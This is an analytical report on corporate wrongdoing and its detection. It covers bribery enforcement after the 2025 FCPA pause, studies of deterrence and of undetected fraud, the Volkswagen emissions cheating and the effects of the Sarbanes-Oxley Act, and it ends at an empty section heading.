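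The evidence for the direction of the effect is much better than the evidence for its size. The average past target gained $160 million, slightly more than the average FCPA penalty of $150 million, but most of these companies would never have paid another penalty. If one in ten would have paid during Trump's term, the pause saved the average company only $15 million in expected penalties. The rest of the gain could reflect legal fees, damage to reputation or contracts that investors thought bribes would win. Some may also be noise, since a movement of less than 1 percent in the shares of a company the size of Exxon is worth billions. The study also estimates that, more than a month later, the average past target was worth $6.5 billion more than it would otherwise have been. For 261 companies that comes to about $1.7 trillion, far too much to attribute to a bribery law.

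Share prices also reflect only what investors expected. They would have risen even if nobody had paid an extra bribe, because a company under investigation for old bribes becomes more valuable when the investigation looks likely to end. The study therefore supports the claim that investors took the threat of enforcement seriously, but it can't show whether bribery increased.

### Bribery enforcement since the pause

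The pause in FCPA enforcement ended early, on 9 June 2025, when the Justice Department issued new guidelines. Prosecutors are now to consider whether a case involves cartels or other international criminal organisations, harms identifiable American competitors, threatens national security or shows strong signs of corrupt intent by particular people. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) counts eight FCPA and related actions in 2025. The average was 24 a year under President Biden and 41 in Trump's first term.

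None of the eight came from the SEC, which shares responsibility for enforcing the Act. According to Jaclyn Jaeger in *Compliance Week*, the agency had last gone a whole year without a bribery case in 1999. The Justice Department's bribery unit also shrank, reportedly from 32 prosecutors to 15 between January and July 2025 (Johnson, 2025, *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*), while the law firm Paul, Weiss puts the loss at about a third.

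Enforcement has remained slow in 2026 but has not stopped. The SEC had brought no new FCPA cases by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has worked mainly on cases against individuals, with mixed results. In April a judge threw out the conviction of Ramón Rovirosa, charged in the first new indictment after the pause, because prosecutors had not called the translators of key messages as witnesses. In May the department asked a court to dismiss charges against the Indian billionaire Gautam Adani over an alleged $265 million bribery scheme, arguing that India was better placed to handle the matter.

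A few companies have settled. TIGO Guatemala, a telephone company, agreed in November 2025 to pay $118.2 million. A&O Shearman's *DOJ and Agricultural Company Enter $10 Million Deferred Prosecution Agreement* describes a smaller settlement in 2026. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reports that in November 2026 prosecutors announced their first case under a 2023 companion law that punishes foreign officials who take bribes.

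A company that pays a bribe today still runs some risk, because prosecutors usually have five years to bring a charge and a later administration could punish conduct that this one ignores. A bill introduced in March 2026 would give them longer, according to the University of Strathclyde's *What happens when corruption becomes profitable?* (2026). Cases also lag far behind the conduct, so any increase in bribery since the pause may not show up in court records until the 2030s. TIGO Guatemala, for example, paid its bribes between 2012 and 2018.

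### Regulators and reporters nearby

Other changes in enforcement happened long enough ago that researchers have studied what companies did afterwards. Several of these studies are about how closely companies were monitored.

Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, asked whether companies near an SEC office kept more honest accounts. They identified 331 companies that had to correct overstated profits between January 1997 and June 2002, and compared each county's share of these companies with its share of all listed companies. Of the counties with the fewest corrections relative to their share of listed companies, 49 percent were within 100 kilometres of one of the SEC's main offices, compared with 27 percent of the counties with the most.

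Corrections depend on someone finding the problem, so fewer corrections near the SEC's offices could mean that fewer problems were found there. But the SEC was also more likely to take action against companies near its offices. If those companies had misreported as often as others, the extra scrutiny should have led to more corrections. This makes it more likely that nearby companies misreported less.

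The main weakness of Kedia and Rajgopal's study is that companies don't choose their locations at random. A bank in New York differs from a software firm near Seattle in many ways besides its distance from a regulator, and the study period included the technology boom and crash. Kedia and Rajgopal adjusted for local growth, the share of jobs in technology and other differences, but they may have missed some. They also found fewer corrections in counties where the SEC had already brought several cases. The data could not show whether this was because other companies learned from those cases or because the SEC had already caught the local cheats.

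Closing a regulator's office gives a better test, because the companies stay where they are. According to *It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance* (2017), insider trading increased at companies near the SEC offices that closed in Houston and Seattle, compared with similar companies elsewhere. The data came from the SEC's own cases. Better detection is unlikely to explain the increase, because the SEC should have found fewer cases once its staff had left.

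Local newspapers can affect how companies behave even without the power to fine them, by embarrassing them and alerting those who do have that power. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied 33 closures of American daily papers and the 1,357 nearby plants, shops and offices of listed companies. They compared these sites with others in the same state and year whose local paper had not closed. Over the next three years, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent at the sites that had lost a paper.

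The gap between those two figures is probably misleading. Most sites have no violation in a given year, so the researchers added one to every figure before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. The results are therefore hard to read as ordinary percentages. Both figures are roughly what we would see if every hundred sites committed one or two more violations a year, each with a typical penalty of $15,000. The unadjusted average was about 16 violations per hundred sites, so that would be an increase of around a tenth. The violations need not have become more serious.

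A more obvious objection is that newspapers close in declining towns, where struggling companies may also break more rules. Heese and his colleagues answered that the rise in violations was concentrated in counties with only one paper, and that it remained when they compared sites of the same company in the same year. They also found more violations after closures that followed the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took away the papers' income from classified advertisements. This is their most persuasive answer, because Craigslist had little to do with the state of local factories.

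As in the SEC study, the data include only violations that an authority detected. The number of federal safety inspections did not change noticeably after a closure, so closer scrutiny by regulators is unlikely to explain the increase. Toxic releases, which plants report themselves, rose by about 18 percent in a smaller sample. If newspapers also help regulators find violations, misconduct may have increased more than the records show.

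### Publicity and confession

Regulators can create publicity themselves. From 2009, OSHA issued a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a threshold of about $40,000. A plant with penalties of $41,000 was probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, but only the first would appear in the local news. In a 2020 study, the economist Matthew Johnson measured general deterrence by comparing the neighbours of plants just above the threshold with the neighbours of plants just below it.

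After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one plant, later inspections found 73 percent fewer violations at plants in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Injuries at the neighbouring plants also fell, so the drop in violations was not entirely due to inspectors becoming less strict.

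These effects are very large and may not apply elsewhere. The comparison is most reliable for penalties close to the threshold, and less informative about trivial violations or national scandals. The figure of 210 also depends on the effect of an ordinary inspection on other plants, which is small and hard to estimate. The study cannot fully separate fear of bad publicity from the simpler explanation that managers read the news and realised OSHA was active nearby. Either way, a press release costs almost nothing, and most inspections go unnoticed outside the plant.

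Price-fixing is harder to see than a missing guard rail, but every member of a cartel knows about it. In August 1993 the Justice Department made leniency much more generous for the first company to confess. If no investigation had begun, the company would automatically escape criminal charges, and so would its cooperating employees. It might still qualify after an investigation had started. The other members would face the full penalties, so each had a reason to confess first. Rewards for whistleblowers rely on the same idea.

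In 2009, the economist Nathan Miller examined the effect using all the cartel cases the department brought over 20 years. He could not count undiscovered cartels, so he worked out how successful leniency would change the number of discoveries. Discoveries should first rise, as members of existing cartels confess, and then fall below their old level, because fewer new cartels form. The actual number of discoveries followed this pattern. Using a model fitted to the data, Miller estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62 percent and reduced cartel formation by 59 percent.

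The number of cartels discovered can fall because fewer are forming. Suppose 20 cartels form each year, the authorities find 20 percent of existing cartels each year, and cartels end only when found. The number of cartels settles at 100, and the authorities find 20 a year. Now suppose a leniency programme raises the detection rate to 32 percent and only 8 new cartels form each year. Discoveries rise to 28 in the first year, fall to 17 by the third and eventually settle at 8. An official who saw only the later figures might conclude that the programme had stopped working.

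But the policy changed for the whole country at once, so Miller had no group of unaffected cartels for comparison. Discoveries might have fallen because the remaining cartels hid better, or because prosecutors turned to fewer and larger international cases. The early rise in discoveries is good evidence that leniency exposed cartels, but the evidence that it deterred new ones is weaker because it depends on the model's assumptions about undiscovered cartels.

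### Violations that move

In most of these studies, the legal penalties stayed roughly the same while the chance of exposure changed, and companies' conduct changed with it. Individuals likewise responded more to the risk of being caught than to the length of the sentence. No single study is conclusive, but the studies have different weaknesses. A town's decline might explain what happened after its newspaper closed, but it would not explain why safety improved around plants just above OSHA's threshold.

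If people follow rules because they are being watched, they have a reason to break them when or where nobody is looking. Under the Clean Air Act, many American monitors measure particles in the air only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images and found that the air near these monitors was significantly worse on unmonitored days, by about 1.6 percent according to an article quoted in Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021).

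Differences between towns cannot explain why pollution is lower on monitoring days, because the comparison is between days at the same place. Weekends cannot explain it either, because monitoring follows a six-day cycle and so falls equally often on every day of the week. Where the authorities retired a monitor, pollution on the former monitoring days rose to match other days.

It is less clear who was responsible. The federal standard applies to the air in an area, so local governments also have a reason to keep the readings low. Zou found that cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which may have persuaded drivers to leave their cars at home. The American Economic Association notes that places with the largest gaps tend to have wood-products factories and mines, which suggests but does not establish that industry played some part. The average gap is also small, and satellites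 measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere rather than the air people breathe.

Some authorities may have gone further and switched the monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that tended to stop recording when local officials had forecast high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Monitors can also fail because of bad conditions, so the pattern is grounds for suspicion but not proof in any one case. Continuous monitoring would prevent the first kind of evasion, but it would do little to stop authorities from switching monitors off unless someone also checked for missing data.

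Stricter enforcement can also move a violation from one company to another instead of preventing it. The 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires its members to punish their own companies for bribing foreign officials. Suppose a German and a Chinese company compete for a building permit and the official wants a bribe. If the German company refuses for fear of punishment, the Chinese company, which the convention does not cover, may pay the bribe and win the permit.

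Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky studied the convention's effect in 2018 through surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. Few managers would admit to bribery directly, so Jensen and Malesky gave them a list of activities and asked only how many they had engaged in. A random half received a list that also included bribery, and the difference between the two groups' average answers gave the share of companies that paid. Bribery fell among companies from countries in the convention compared with other companies. But Crippa and colleagues cite later evidence that companies from countries outside it, including Chinese and Singaporean ones, responded by paying more bribes.

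This displacement also makes the convention look more effective than it was. Suppose 30 out of 100 companies in each group pay bribes at first, and the number then falls to 20 in the covered group and rises to 36 in the other. Comparing the groups suggests that the convention prevented 16 companies from paying, but the total has fallen by only four, from 60 to 56.

Trump's complaint about unfair competition therefore has some basis, although the convention covers many of American companies' main rivals. How much an honest company loses also depends on whether it can win business without bribes. But pausing the FCPA is a doubtful remedy. American authorities brought 59 percent of the world's foreign-bribery cases against companies between 2000 and 2018, and many of the targets were foreign. Alice Johnson reports that former OECD officials made this point in a letter to Bondi and added that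 foreign officials might now demand more bribes from American companies. A general pause would free those companies' foreign competitors from the threat of prosecution, unless European prosecutors took over the cases. If American prosecutors pursued only foreign companies, other governments would have less reason to help them gather evidence.

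## Estimates of how much corporate wrongdoing goes undetected

To estimate how many violations are missing from the records, researchers need an event that suddenly made violations harder to hide at some companies but not at others. Arthur Andersen's collapse was such an event. About a fifth of large American listed companies had used the firm in 2001, and they had to find a new auditor while people were looking for more frauds like Enron's.

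Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 of Andersen's former clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They considered only misconduct that began before 30 November 2001, and counted how much of it came to light between then and the end of 2003. The former clients' new auditors wanted to expose Andersen's mistakes before anyone could blame them for the same ones. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also had special reason to examine these companies. Nobody had expected Andersen's collapse, so its clients could not have stopped cheating beforehand to prepare for it.

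### From a ratio to a detection rate

Suppose that 12 percent of the companies in each group were hiding a fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. Fraud would then come to light at 12 percent of those clients. If it came to light at only 4 percent of the other companies, ordinary scrutiny must have found a third of their frauds. The true share of offenders cancels out, so the calculation needs only two observable figures:

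detection rate = share caught among other companies ÷ share caught among former Andersen clients

Dyck and colleagues applied this to four measures of misconduct. The case counts for each group follow from the totals and rates they report.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
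| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholder suits for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

They prefer the first two measures, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but would probably miss other kinds of deception. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, misled its shareholders by not telling them that its revenue depended on price-fixing. Combining the first two measures gives a detection rate of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent.

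In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.39 percent of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later led to a shareholder suit. If these were 33.2 percent of all offenders, the full share was about 10 percent (3.39 ÷ 0.332), with an interval of 7 to 14 percent. The frauds are described as alleged because companies almost always settle such suits, so no court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. The same method implies that 41 percent of companies misreported their accounts in some way each year, but many of those errors may have been unimportant.

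The weakest step is dividing the number of shareholder suits by a detection rate of 33 percent, which comes mostly from corrected accounts. Using the rate for shareholder suits, 47 percent, lowers the estimated share of companies committing fraud to 7.2 percent. Dyck and colleagues reply that 47 percent is too high, since new auditors could not have found everything that shareholders sue over. This objection is reasonable, but it does not show that 33 percent is the right rate.

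### Whether Andersen's clients were worse

The calculation also fails if Andersen's clients had more wrongdoing to detect in the first place. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant evidence that Andersen's clients were worse. Andersen's clients corrected their accounts slightly more often (16.4 percent against 13.7 percent), but the difference could be chance. If it was real, allowing for it would raise the detection rate for this measure from 34 to about 40 percent.

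Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, examined about 1,000 large companies from 1997 to 2001 and found that Andersen's clients corrected their accounts about as often as comparable companies. Vermeer (2005), in *Andersen's Tolerance Toward Aggressive Financial Reporting*, looked for profits that relied unusually heavily on accounting judgements and found no difference between 199 Andersen clients and 1,089 clients of the other big firms.

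The most serious contrary evidence concerns Andersen's last months. *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality* (2011) found no general weakness in Andersen's audits between 1992 and 2001. But after Andersen split from its consulting arm in August 2000, the clients most likely to face lawsuits used more aggressive accounting than similar clients of its rivals. Some of the misconduct that surfaced in 2002 and 2003 could have started then. If so, part of the gap between the groups exists because Andersen's clients behaved worse, and ordinary scrutiny catches more than a third of frauds.

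Dyck and colleagues also checked whether Andersen's former clients still got into more trouble than other companies after the extra attention had faded. From 2004 to 2006, the former clients had about as many corrected accounts and SEC cases as other companies. They faced somewhat more shareholder suits, but there were only 53 suits across both groups, so the difference could easily be chance.

The results for corrected accounts were also similar when the economists left out one industry or region at a time, with detection rates between 30 and 40 percent. The rate for frauds that auditors helped to expose was much less stable, doubling to 59 percent without communication and transport companies. That rate is based on seven cases in one group and fourteen in the other, so its instability is unsurprising.

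### A lower bound, with conditions

Dyck and colleagues call their 10 percent a lower bound because the new scrutiny probably missed some frauds. If it found only 80 percent of those at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be 27 percent instead of 33, and about 13 percent of companies would be committing fraud. By one estimate, a quarter of Andersen's clients that changed firms kept the same audit partner, who had also moved. These partners may not have wanted to expose their own mistakes. Auditors of other companies probably also became more careful after Enron, which would have narrowed the gap in detection between those companies and Andersen's former clients and made ordinary detection look better than it was.

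These are good reasons to think the method misses some fraud. But the figure is a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies and the companies that settled had done something wrong.

Earlier drafts show how much the estimate depends on how fraud is measured. In the 2014 draft of *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used frauds exposed by auditors to estimate a detection rate of 26.7 percent. They also raised the share of companies caught to 4.0 percent to allow for frauds that would come out later. These figures implied that 15 percent of large companies, or one in seven, were committing fraud. Other measures in the same draft implied 7 to 9 percent. The estimate was one in eight in a 2017 draft and 11 percent in the 2021 version. The drafts all relied on the same event, Andersen's collapse, so the fall from 15 to 10 percent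 came mainly from changes in how the economists measured fraud.

In the published paper, Dyck and colleagues also estimate what fraud costs shareholders. Earlier research found that a company loses about 25 percent of its market value through reputational damage when its fraud is exposed. For hidden frauds, they used 10.9 percent, the amount by which the shares of companies with suspicious accounts lagged behind others over a year. If a third of frauds are exposed, the average fraud costs 15.6 percent of a company's value. With 10 percent of companies committing fraud, the annual cost is 1.6 percent of the value of all listed companies, or $830 billion at 2021 prices.

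This estimate is probably too high in one respect, because it counts the 25 percent loss in every year a fraud lasts, although the company suffers it only once. The 2014 draft instead divided the cost by the average length of a fraud. The frauds that came to light lasted between one and a half and two years, and spreading the loss over that time would reduce the annual cost to about 1.2 or 1.3 percent. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out losses to employees, lenders and honest competitors.

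### Estimates without a natural experiment

Without an event like Andersen's collapse, the records are consistent with almost any amount of hidden fraud. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, a study of deliberate breaches of American accounting rules, notes that if 4 percent of companies correct their accounts, this could mean that 4 percent cheat and all are caught, or that all cheat and 4 percent are caught. Dyck and colleagues report that the study's model of managers' decisions implies that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that the chance of detection is 6 percent.

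In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues tried a second method, based on six circumstances that make exposure more likely, such as heavy press coverage, many stock analysts and rewards for employees who report. In their model, the chance that a company would be caught committing fraud was 8.44 percent when all six were present and 1.84 percent otherwise. If all fraud is detected when all six are present, 22 percent is normally detected, which implies that 18 percent of companies were committing fraud.

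Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, instead used past enforcement cases to predict which companies were misreporting. They estimate that 22.3 percent of companies misreport in an average year in ways that regulators could punish, and that regulators eventually punish only 3.5 percent of companies that start misreporting. That is far below one third, partly because a company can correct its accounts or settle with shareholders without a regulator punishing it. By Becker's formula, the right fine would be three times the harm at a 33 percent chance of punishment and almost 29 times at 3.5 percent.

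### The chance of catching a cartel

Economists have mostly estimated a cartel's chance of being caught in a given year. In 1991 Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard studied 184 American price-fixing cases from 1961 to 1988, using the dates each conspiracy began and ended. If every cartel faces the same risk each year, that risk determines how long cartels survive on average, so a risk of one in seven implies an average life of seven years. Bryant and Eckard put the annual chance of being caught at between 13 and 17 percent. In 2008 Emmanuel Combe, Constance Monnier and Renaud Legal applied the method to 86 European cartels and got about 13 percent.

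At 15 percent a year, a cartel that runs for six years has a 62 percent chance of being caught, which is much higher than the figure for fraud. The economists presented their estimates as upper limits, however, because both samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught. If for every such cartel there were another, better organised, that nobody would ever discover, the average annual risk would be half the estimate. The data cannot show how far below the estimates the true risk is. The American cases also came before the more generous leniency policy of 1993, which probably raised the risk.

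### What companies find in their own files

Companies know about some misconduct that the authorities don't. *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) uses confidential records from three large multinationals with an average of about 96,000 employees. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* reports the study's 2017 figures. The companies' own investigators confirmed an average of 128 cases per company, including 18 of bribery and 16 of accounting fraud. The most inclusive public database listed an average of two violations per company that year.

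Three companies that agreed to share their files may not be typical, so Soltes compared their figures with data from NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for thousands of firms. These firms received 1.4 reports per 100 employees, equivalent to 1,344 a year at a company with 96,000 employees. About 18.5 percent concerned corporate misconduct, and investigators confirmed half of all reports, so such a company would have about 124 confirmed cases.

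Two in 128 is not a reliable estimate of the share of violations that the authorities catch. An internal case may involve one salesman and one improper payment, whereas a single bribery prosecution can cover hundreds of payments over several years. The authorities might also have had no interest in many of the smaller cases. And a hotline is unlikely to produce a confirmed case against the executives who control the investigation, so some of the most serious misconduct is probably missing from the files.

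The files do show that a company's public record reveals little about what happens inside it. None of the three companies had appeared in that year's Justice Department, SEC or securities-fraud records. A long list of internal cases may even be a good sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that companies whose employees made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements.

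### Volkswagen and the test it knew about

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, because the cars passed every time.

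The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and wanted to show that cleaner diesels were possible. In 2013 engineers from West Virginia University tested three cars for the group on ordinary roads, using portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was generally within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had repeated the tests and refused to approve its next models. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

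This case shows that the number of inspections can be a poor guide to the probability of detection, because a company can prepare for a test it knows about. Companies can also prepare for the pollution monitors that run one day in six. This one case cannot show how common such cheating is.

### Who finds fraud

The SEC and company auditors expose only a minority of the frauds that come to light, although they have the most obvious duty to look for false accounts. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that the companies did not themselves reveal, employees exposed 17 percent, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

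The SEC does better at spotting errors in published accounts. According to a study described by Financial Executives International (2020), the agency had asked about the relevant error in 34 percent of cases where companies later corrected their accounts. The similarity to the detection rate from the Andersen study is a coincidence, because the 34 percent figure leaves out every error that nobody corrected.

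Employees often know about a fraud long before anyone else does, but reporting it can ruin their careers. In 82 percent of the cases where the 2010 study could name the employee who exposed the fraud, that employee reported being fired, pushed out or given different duties. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the American government can receive a share of what it recovers. Such claims are common in healthcare, where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

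### Paying for tips

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 extended rewards to people who report securities violations. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects. Such a programme would have given Enron's internal critics a financial reason to go to the regulator.

In 2022 Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether the new rewards deterred accounting fraud. Some companies already faced similar rewards under state laws because state pension funds held their shares, so the federal programme changed less for them. Compared with these companies, those newly exposed to rewards became 12 to 22 percent less likely to commit fraud. Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu also found that companies more exposed to the programme became less aggressive in their accounting. These results suggest general deterrence, although the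 programme began soon after the financial crisis, when companies' profit reporting was changing in many other ways.

In 2021, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested the common objection that large rewards for whistleblowers attract worthless claims. They studied suits under the False Claims Act, using court decisions that made rewards more attractive in some parts of the United States than in others. Where the incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more suits, and a larger share of suits ended in a settlement. If the extra claims had been mostly worthless, that share should have fallen.

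## The Sarbanes–Oxley Act: what it changed and what followed

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002, less than eight months after Enron went bankrupt and days after WorldCom, a telephone company with an even larger accounting fraud, did the same. Only three members of the House and no senators voted against it. Falsifying accounts was already illegal. The act tried to make false accounts harder to hide, to hold particular people responsible for them, and to raise the penalties.

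### The main provisions

| Section | Rule | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 101–109 | A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects and disciplines auditors | Detection |
| 301 | Independent directors on an audit committee choose and oversee the auditor, and must accept anonymous complaints from employees | Detection, responsibility |
| 302 | The chief executive and finance chief certify each annual and quarterly report | Personal responsibility |
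| 404 | (a) Managers assess the company's financial controls every year, and (b) the auditor reports on them too | Detection |
| 802 | Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison | Penalties |
| 806 | Employees whose company punishes them for reporting fraud can seek their job back and compensation | Detection |
| 906 | Certifying accounts while knowing that they are false is a crime, with up to 20 years in prison | Penalties, personal responsibility |

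The certifications address cases where nobody in particular at a large company may be responsible for a false figure. A chief executive who has signed the accounts can't easily say that they were somebody else's job, but can still claim to have believed them. Other sections of the Act raised the maximum sentence for mail and wire fraud from five years to 20. If companies' managers are like the individuals in deterrence studies, these longer sentences should deter them less than the provisions that raise the chance of being caught.

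Before 2002 auditors largely regulated themselves. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, describes the earlier oversight board as part-time and dominated by audit firms, with little authority. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget, which comes from fees on companies and audit firms. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year.

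Auditors can prepare for an inspection they know about, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, paid $50 million to settle SEC charges that its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and altered past audit work.

The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Non-audit services fell from 51 percent of the fees companies paid their auditors in 2002 to 21 percent in 2005, although most of the big firms had already begun to sell off their consulting arms. The act has independent directors choose the auditor, but the company still pays. That is a much smaller change than the one in Gujarat, where researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund.

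Section 806 has helped few whistleblowers. Employees file their complaints with OSHA, and the law professor Richard Moberly found in 2007 that they won only 3.6 percent of the cases it decided in the section's first three years. In 2024 the Supreme Court made retaliation claims somewhat easier to win by holding that an employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the decision to punish him.

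### The cost of checking controls

An internal control is a routine that makes error or theft harder, such as having one person approve a payment and another record it. American law had required listed companies to have adequate controls since 1977. Section 404 made them report any serious weaknesses and left it to investors to press companies to fix them. According to one study that Coates and Srinivasan review, a company's shares fell by about 1 percent when it disclosed a weakness. Another study followed 733 companies that had disclosed a weakness. Within a year 59 percent had fixed it, but 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness after three years.

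The checks were expensive. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, companies with average revenues of $5 billion put their first-year costs under section 404 at $4.36 million. Small companies bore a heavier burden relative to their size. Figures reproduced in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* show that in 2004 the smallest companies typically paid $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents.

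In 2007 the PCAOB let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls, and most companies in an SEC survey said that year's reforms had cut their compliance costs by at least a quarter. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that audit fees at 98 companies rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost an exemption from the auditor's check. Internal compliance costs are usually larger: in a survey cited by the GAO, companies with one site spent about $700,000 a year and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million.

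Regulators and Congress also exempted more and more companies from section 404(b), the auditor's check. The SEC kept postponing it for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted many companies with revenues below $100 million.

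### Whether accounts became more reliable

These exemptions gave researchers a natural experiment, because from 2004 companies just above the $75 million threshold had to comply with section 404, while similar ones just below it could wait. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) found that complying companies reported their profits more cautiously, but that compliance cost small firms enough to reduce their market value on balance.

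Some companies had deliberately kept the value of their shares below the threshold, so Iliev predicted which companies would have to comply using their share value in 2002, before they had much reason to keep it low. His result is good evidence about small companies in the first, most expensive years, but weaker evidence about large companies or the cheaper checks that followed the 2007 reforms.

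Exempting small companies also has costs. In 2017 Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but earned $719 million less because they did not fix weaknesses in their controls. The second figure is much less certain because it depends on an estimate of how many weaknesses an auditor would have found.

Managers can inflate profits through accruals, the estimates that go into accounts. A bank, for example, can raise its profit by assuming that fewer borrowers will default. Managers can also change what the company does, for example by cancelling advertising in December. Auditors can challenge an estimate, but cancelling advertising is a legal business decision, even if it damages later sales. If checks on the accounts improve, managers may therefore inflate profits this way instead.

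Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, found that manipulation of accruals rose steadily from 1987 until the act passed and then fell, while manipulation of real activities fell before the act and rose after it. They inferred that managers had switched from one method to the other. If so, some of the apparent gain in honesty came with worse business decisions.

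This widely cited result may not hold. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, which controlled for more of the other influences on managers, found that both kinds of manipulation fell at first. Manipulation of accruals later returned to its old level, while manipulation of real activities stayed lower, which is almost the opposite of a lasting switch from accruals to real activities. Researchers can't observe either kind directly, so they estimate what a company's accruals and spending would normally be and treat any difference as manipulation. Their findings therefore depend heavily on what they consider normal.

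Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, are easier to observe but harder to interpret. They peaked in 2006, four years after the act, perhaps because the new checks were uncovering old errors. Most also do not involve fraud. The GAO cites a study that found fraud in only 312 of 18,797 restatements over 25 years.

Only about a third of companies that made a material restatement had reported a weakness in their controls beforehand, according to a 2011 study by Sarah Rice and David Weber. They and a colleague later found that, after a restatement, companies that had reported a weakness were more likely to face lawsuits and SEC sanctions than those that had not. A manager who has reported a weakness can hardly claim not to have known about it. Arlen identified the same problem with monitoring, which produces evidence against the company.

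Companies exempt from the auditor's check report ineffective controls more often. The SEC's proposed rule *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) shows that from 2021 to 2024 about 42 percent of the smallest class of companies did so, against 16 percent of the middle class and 5 percent of the largest. But material restatements were only slightly more common in the smallest class than in the middle one (5.4 against 4.8 percent). Exempt companies are generally smaller, and many have little revenue and simple accounts, so the comparison doesn't show what the auditor's check achieves.

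The 2020 exemption provides a better test. A dissenting commissioner warned in the SEC's *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements* that the exemption would increase the risk of unreliable accounts. A 2024 working paper by Jennifer McCallen and three colleagues found no significant decline in the quality of controls or reporting at the newly exempt companies. These companies have low revenues, so they are a poor guide to what would happen at a large manufacturer.

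### Separating the act from the events of 2002

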